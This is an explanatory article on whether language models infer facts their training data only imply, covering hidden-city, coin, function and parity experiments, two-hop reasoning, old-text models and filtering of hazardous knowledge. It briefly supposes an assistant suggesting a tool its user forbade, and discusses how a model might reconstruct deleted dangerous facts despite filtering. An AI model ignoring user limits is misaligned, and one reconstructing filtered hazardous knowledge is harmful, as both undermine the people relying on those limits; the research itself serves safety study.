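ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. They are also closed-ended, with a fixed goal for every level. ARC Prize states that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra's score makes Astra a general intelligence.

Determinism makes hidden rules much easier to learn because a single observation can refute a theory. OPINE-World relies on this when it treats a mixed result as a sign that its theory is missing a distinction. A robot whose gripper slips once in ten attempts can't draw that conclusion, because the slip may be due to chance. Mistakes also do little harm in the games, since players can restart a level and some games let them undo a move.

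The games also enforce their own rules, so a player can't reach the goal by breaking one. A player that walks into a wall, for example, stays where it is. By contrast, a delivery robot can drive through a barrier, and a household assistant can suggest a tool its user has forbidden. Astra's results are good evidence that a model with adequate memory can discover unexplained limits and reach the goal within them, but they don't show whether it would respect a limit it could ignore.

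## Facts left out of the training data but implied by it

A player of ARC-AGI-3 can test a guess by making a move, whereas a language model's training data may already contain the evidence for a fact, spread over thousands of documents that never state it. In the flood example, two different worlds fitted the same training data. Sometimes only one world fits, so the data imply the answer. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether language models infer such facts.

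### Locating an unnamed city

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a code name, such as City 50337.

A flat map shows why distances are enough. Suppose city B is 3,000 km east of city A, and City 50337 is 5,000 km from A and 4,000 km from B. If x and y are its distances east and north of A, in thousands of kilometres, then

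x² + y² = 25
(x − 3)² + y² = 16

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 6x − 9 = 9, so x = 3 and y is either 4 or −4. The distance to a third city, 8,000 km north of A, determines which value of y is correct, because that city is 5,000 km from the northern candidate and about 12,400 km from the southern one. The same reasoning works on a globe.

The real distances included random errors of up to 200 km, but the researchers measured each hidden place against 500 known cities, so the errors largely average out. They used no known city within 2,000 km of the hidden place, since a nearby city could have revealed its location.

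The distances determine the city's location but not its name, so to answer "Paris", the model also has to use what it learned about Paris in its original training. The prompt helped somewhat by stating that a company encodes real cities with ID numbers.

Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly in 56% of their answers on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. When asked to pick a common food in that city from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. Unlike the transformer trained on planetary orbits, GPT-3.5 could often state the fact behind its predictions.

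The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers chose famous cities because the models favored familiar answers over the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. This suggests that models may also miss hidden constraints, which tend to be exceptions to what a model has seen most often.

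### Coins, functions and parities

Four other tasks hid different kinds of fact:

| Task | Each training example | Hidden fact | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | Whether a biased coin favours one side 70% or 80% of the time | Low accuracy, but above guessing |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Correct code for most simple functions |
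| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function name | Which two of five functions produced the data | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of four to six hidden values, each 0 or 1, is odd | Each value | 80% probability on the right value (guessing gives 50%) |

The coin task requires pooling evidence from many flips. Over n flips, the share of heads typically varies by about 0.43/√n. To tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin nine times out of ten, half the gap between them (0.05) must be about 1.28 times that variation, so n ≈ 123. An exact calculation by Treutlein and colleagues gives 122. All the models favoured 80%, but those trained on an 80% coin favoured it more strongly, and this difference identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

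The parity task requires deduction. If A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + D + E is even, then E must be 1, although neither example gives E's value.

Some failures are hard to explain. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of learning x + 5. They often answered x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they apparently learned that the function adds a small number, but not which number.

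The researchers also put up to 200 training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without fine-tuning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on cities, coins and parities. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used up to 32,000 relevant examples, and the researchers didn't let the model write out its reasoning. A current reasoning model could presumably use geometry to work out the city from 200 distances. Even so, the result is useful evidence that the inference probably happens during fine-tuning, because if GPT-3.5 can't work out the city with the distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so by recalling them as it answers. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found signs that the core of the reasoning takes place in training.

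GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. On three of these, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage was in using what it had learned. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two models or their fine-tuning differ, so size may not be the cause. On the parity task, the smaller version of the openly available Llama 3 was better at stating the hidden values, while the larger one was better at some uses of them in code.

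### A push towards a familiar concept

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on a newer model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, with mixed success. They used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. When they trained additions in every layer, the model almost never identified the hidden city or function. It did much better with an addition in a single well-chosen layer, possibly because it had less room to memorise the examples.

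They then found that, in most of the tasks, the addition pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Researchers call such a push a steering vector. Training only a vector, with no other change to the model, worked as well as LoRA or better on these tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents Tokyo internally, with connections to everything it knows about the city, and that fine-tuning creates a push from the code name towards that representation. This explanation is incomplete, since separate training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function.

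If training teaches hidden facts mainly by pushing a model towards representations it already has, the model can infer a fact most easily when it already has the concept. It could learn that an unnamed road is closed because it knows what closures are, but it would have no existing representation of a wholly new kind of limit. The concept needn't be a familiar example, though. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 also learned functions such as x + 883, which it had probably seldom seen defined.

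### Combining facts learned separately

To use a hidden fact, a model usually has to combine it with another. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model has to find the year before it can find the winner. The food question was also a two-hop question.

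Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. Training included 450 such trios of names with the combined question answered, to show the models what to do, and another 243 with only the separate facts. The test used the 243. When the models could write out their reasoning, they generally answered well. When they had to answer at once, the result depended on where the facts had come from:

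| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from original training | About 20% |

The models recalled the invented fact over 99% of the time and the natural one about 65% of the time. If they had always combined the facts they recalled, they would have scored roughly 64% instead of 20%.

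Balesni and colleagues suggested that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce the word "Hay" as an answer, but in a form it can't use to look up Hay's birthplace. If the model first writes the name down, it can find the birthplace, because it then reads the name as ordinary text.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives direct evidence for this explanation. Shi taught three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a changed fact, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan, then asked a question that required combining it with another fact, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of these questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54% of the same questions about the original facts. In most cases, the fine-tuned model's internal representation of "the country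 she is a citizen of" was still closer to that of the old country. Replacing it with the original model's representation of the new country restored most of the lost accuracy.

Shi then added a term to the training objective that does this from the start:

‖h(phrase) − h₀(Japan)‖² / ‖h₀(Japan)‖²

Here h(phrase) is the model's internal state at the end of the phrase, and h₀(Japan) is the original model's state when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Together with a term that holds similar facts about other people in place, this raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%. With this method, one model kept only 66% of the related facts it had known about other people, though it kept just 42% with ordinary fine-tuning. The method also requires the trainer to know which fact to write, so it wouldn't help with a fact that nobody has noticed in the data.

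Other results from 2026 suggest that models don't automatically learn to combine facts from ordinary training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about three people's birth years, even with every fact in the prompt. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a network that answered such questions almost perfectly when they trained it only on the answers. It did so even when the linking entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. When they trained it to predict every word, as developers train language models, its accuracy rose and then fell.

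The largest commercial models do better. Redwood Research tested them on facts they already knew, with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died?" Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra seem to have improved further. But accuracy still falls with each added step, and *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that the number of training examples a small model needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. A long plan would therefore probably depend on written reasoning.

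### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text published before a chosen year, which removes far more from the training data than leaving out one city's name. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge is not a reliable substitute, because that knowledge still affects its answers.

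A model trained only on old text could show whether that text implies later ideas. In 1846, for example, astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations based on irregularities in Uranus's orbit had placed it. Someone could train a model on text up to 1845 and ask it what might explain the irregularities.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether later facts are absent from the training data, which must be established before testing whether a model can infer them. The researchers tested their model, TypewriterLM, and others like it on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured the probability each model assigned to a description of the event and whether it could answer a question about it. Correct answers about events after the cutoff would suggest that later text had leaked into the training data, perhaps through a modern account of an older event. As expected,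 the models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events and answered fewer questions about them correctly. These tests don't measure inference, since text from before 1913 doesn't determine who won an election in 1960.

A failure to derive a later idea would also be hard to interpret. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914. Its output is free of later ideas but less fluent and coherent than real writing of the period. If it failed to explain the orbit of Uranus, its training data might not contain enough evidence, or the model might be too weak to use that evidence.

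### Filtering hazardous facts

Treutlein and colleagues studied hidden cities because developers may want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, from training data. Deleting explicit statements of a fact isn't enough if a model can reconstruct the fact from what remains. But the models in the study learned simple facts from thousands of examples written for the purpose, and the researchers judged that the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct anything dangerous this way.

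There is also evidence that filtering works. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used rules and trained classifiers to remove documents with knowledge related to biological threats, and concluded that this prevents a model from acquiring the targeted capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites a result in which filtering made a 6.9-billion-parameter model ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than the best safeguards added after training did.

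A filtered model that knows a deleted fact may have inferred it, or may have read it in text the filter failed to remove. *Shaping capabilities* points out that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, where a filter that judges whole documents may miss them. Telling the two explanations apart requires searching the remaining data. The city experiment avoided this problem by using code names that had no meaning before the fine-tuning.

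Filtering the training data also doesn't stop someone who already has two of the relevant facts from typing them into the prompt. Experiments by Balesni and colleagues suggest that models combine facts more easily when they are in the prompt than when the models learned them from separate documents.

### From a hidden fact to a plan

To plan around a constraint that its training data only imply, a model has to infer the constraint and apply it at the right step of a plan. Being able to state it is useful but doesn't guarantee either. The experiments tested different parts of this:

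| Experiment | Inferred the fact? | Stated it? | Used it in a further step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden city | Yes | 56% | Food question, 57% |
| Biased coin | Yes | Weakly | Choosing a bet |
| Hidden function | Yes | Most simple ones | Inverting it; combining two, weakly |
| Invented couples (Balesni) | No, training stated it | Almost always | From chance to about 20% |
| Changed citizenship (Shi) | No, training stated it | At least 97% | 30%, or up to 71% with changed training |

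None of these tasks required a multi-step plan. The betting task comes closest, because the model had to act on what it had inferred about a coin's bias. It could stake either 25 or 75 on heads, so it should choose 75 if the coin favours heads and 25 if it favours tails. But this involved only one decision, and the coin was named in the question.

In a planning task, nothing would prompt the model to recall a fact that its training data only implies. Suppose thousands of training documents give travel times that make sense only if a certain ferry doesn't run on Sundays. A question about the ferry's timetable might lead the model to state this rule, but a request for a weekend itinerary might produce a plan that uses the ferry on Sunday. Written reasoning would help only if it covered the timetable.

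Models can have difficulty using even a structure they have inferred from the prompt. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave models either 1,500-token random walks through a hidden layout or 1,500 pairs of neighbouring points, then set them a task that depended on the layout. Leading reasoning models did better than openly available ones, especially when the layout was a simple line, but didn't fully solve the task.

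Researchers could also test the ferry example by fine-tuning a model on the travel times alone, then asking it for the Sunday timetable and, separately, for weekend itineraries. A second copy would be trained on an explicit statement that no ferry runs on Sunday, and a third would be given that rule in its prompt. If the first copy could state the rule but still planned trips that relied on a Sunday ferry, it would have failed to use the fact rather than to infer it. If all three copies made the same mistake, inference would not be the problem, since CoPE has already shown that models often break a rule they have just been given.
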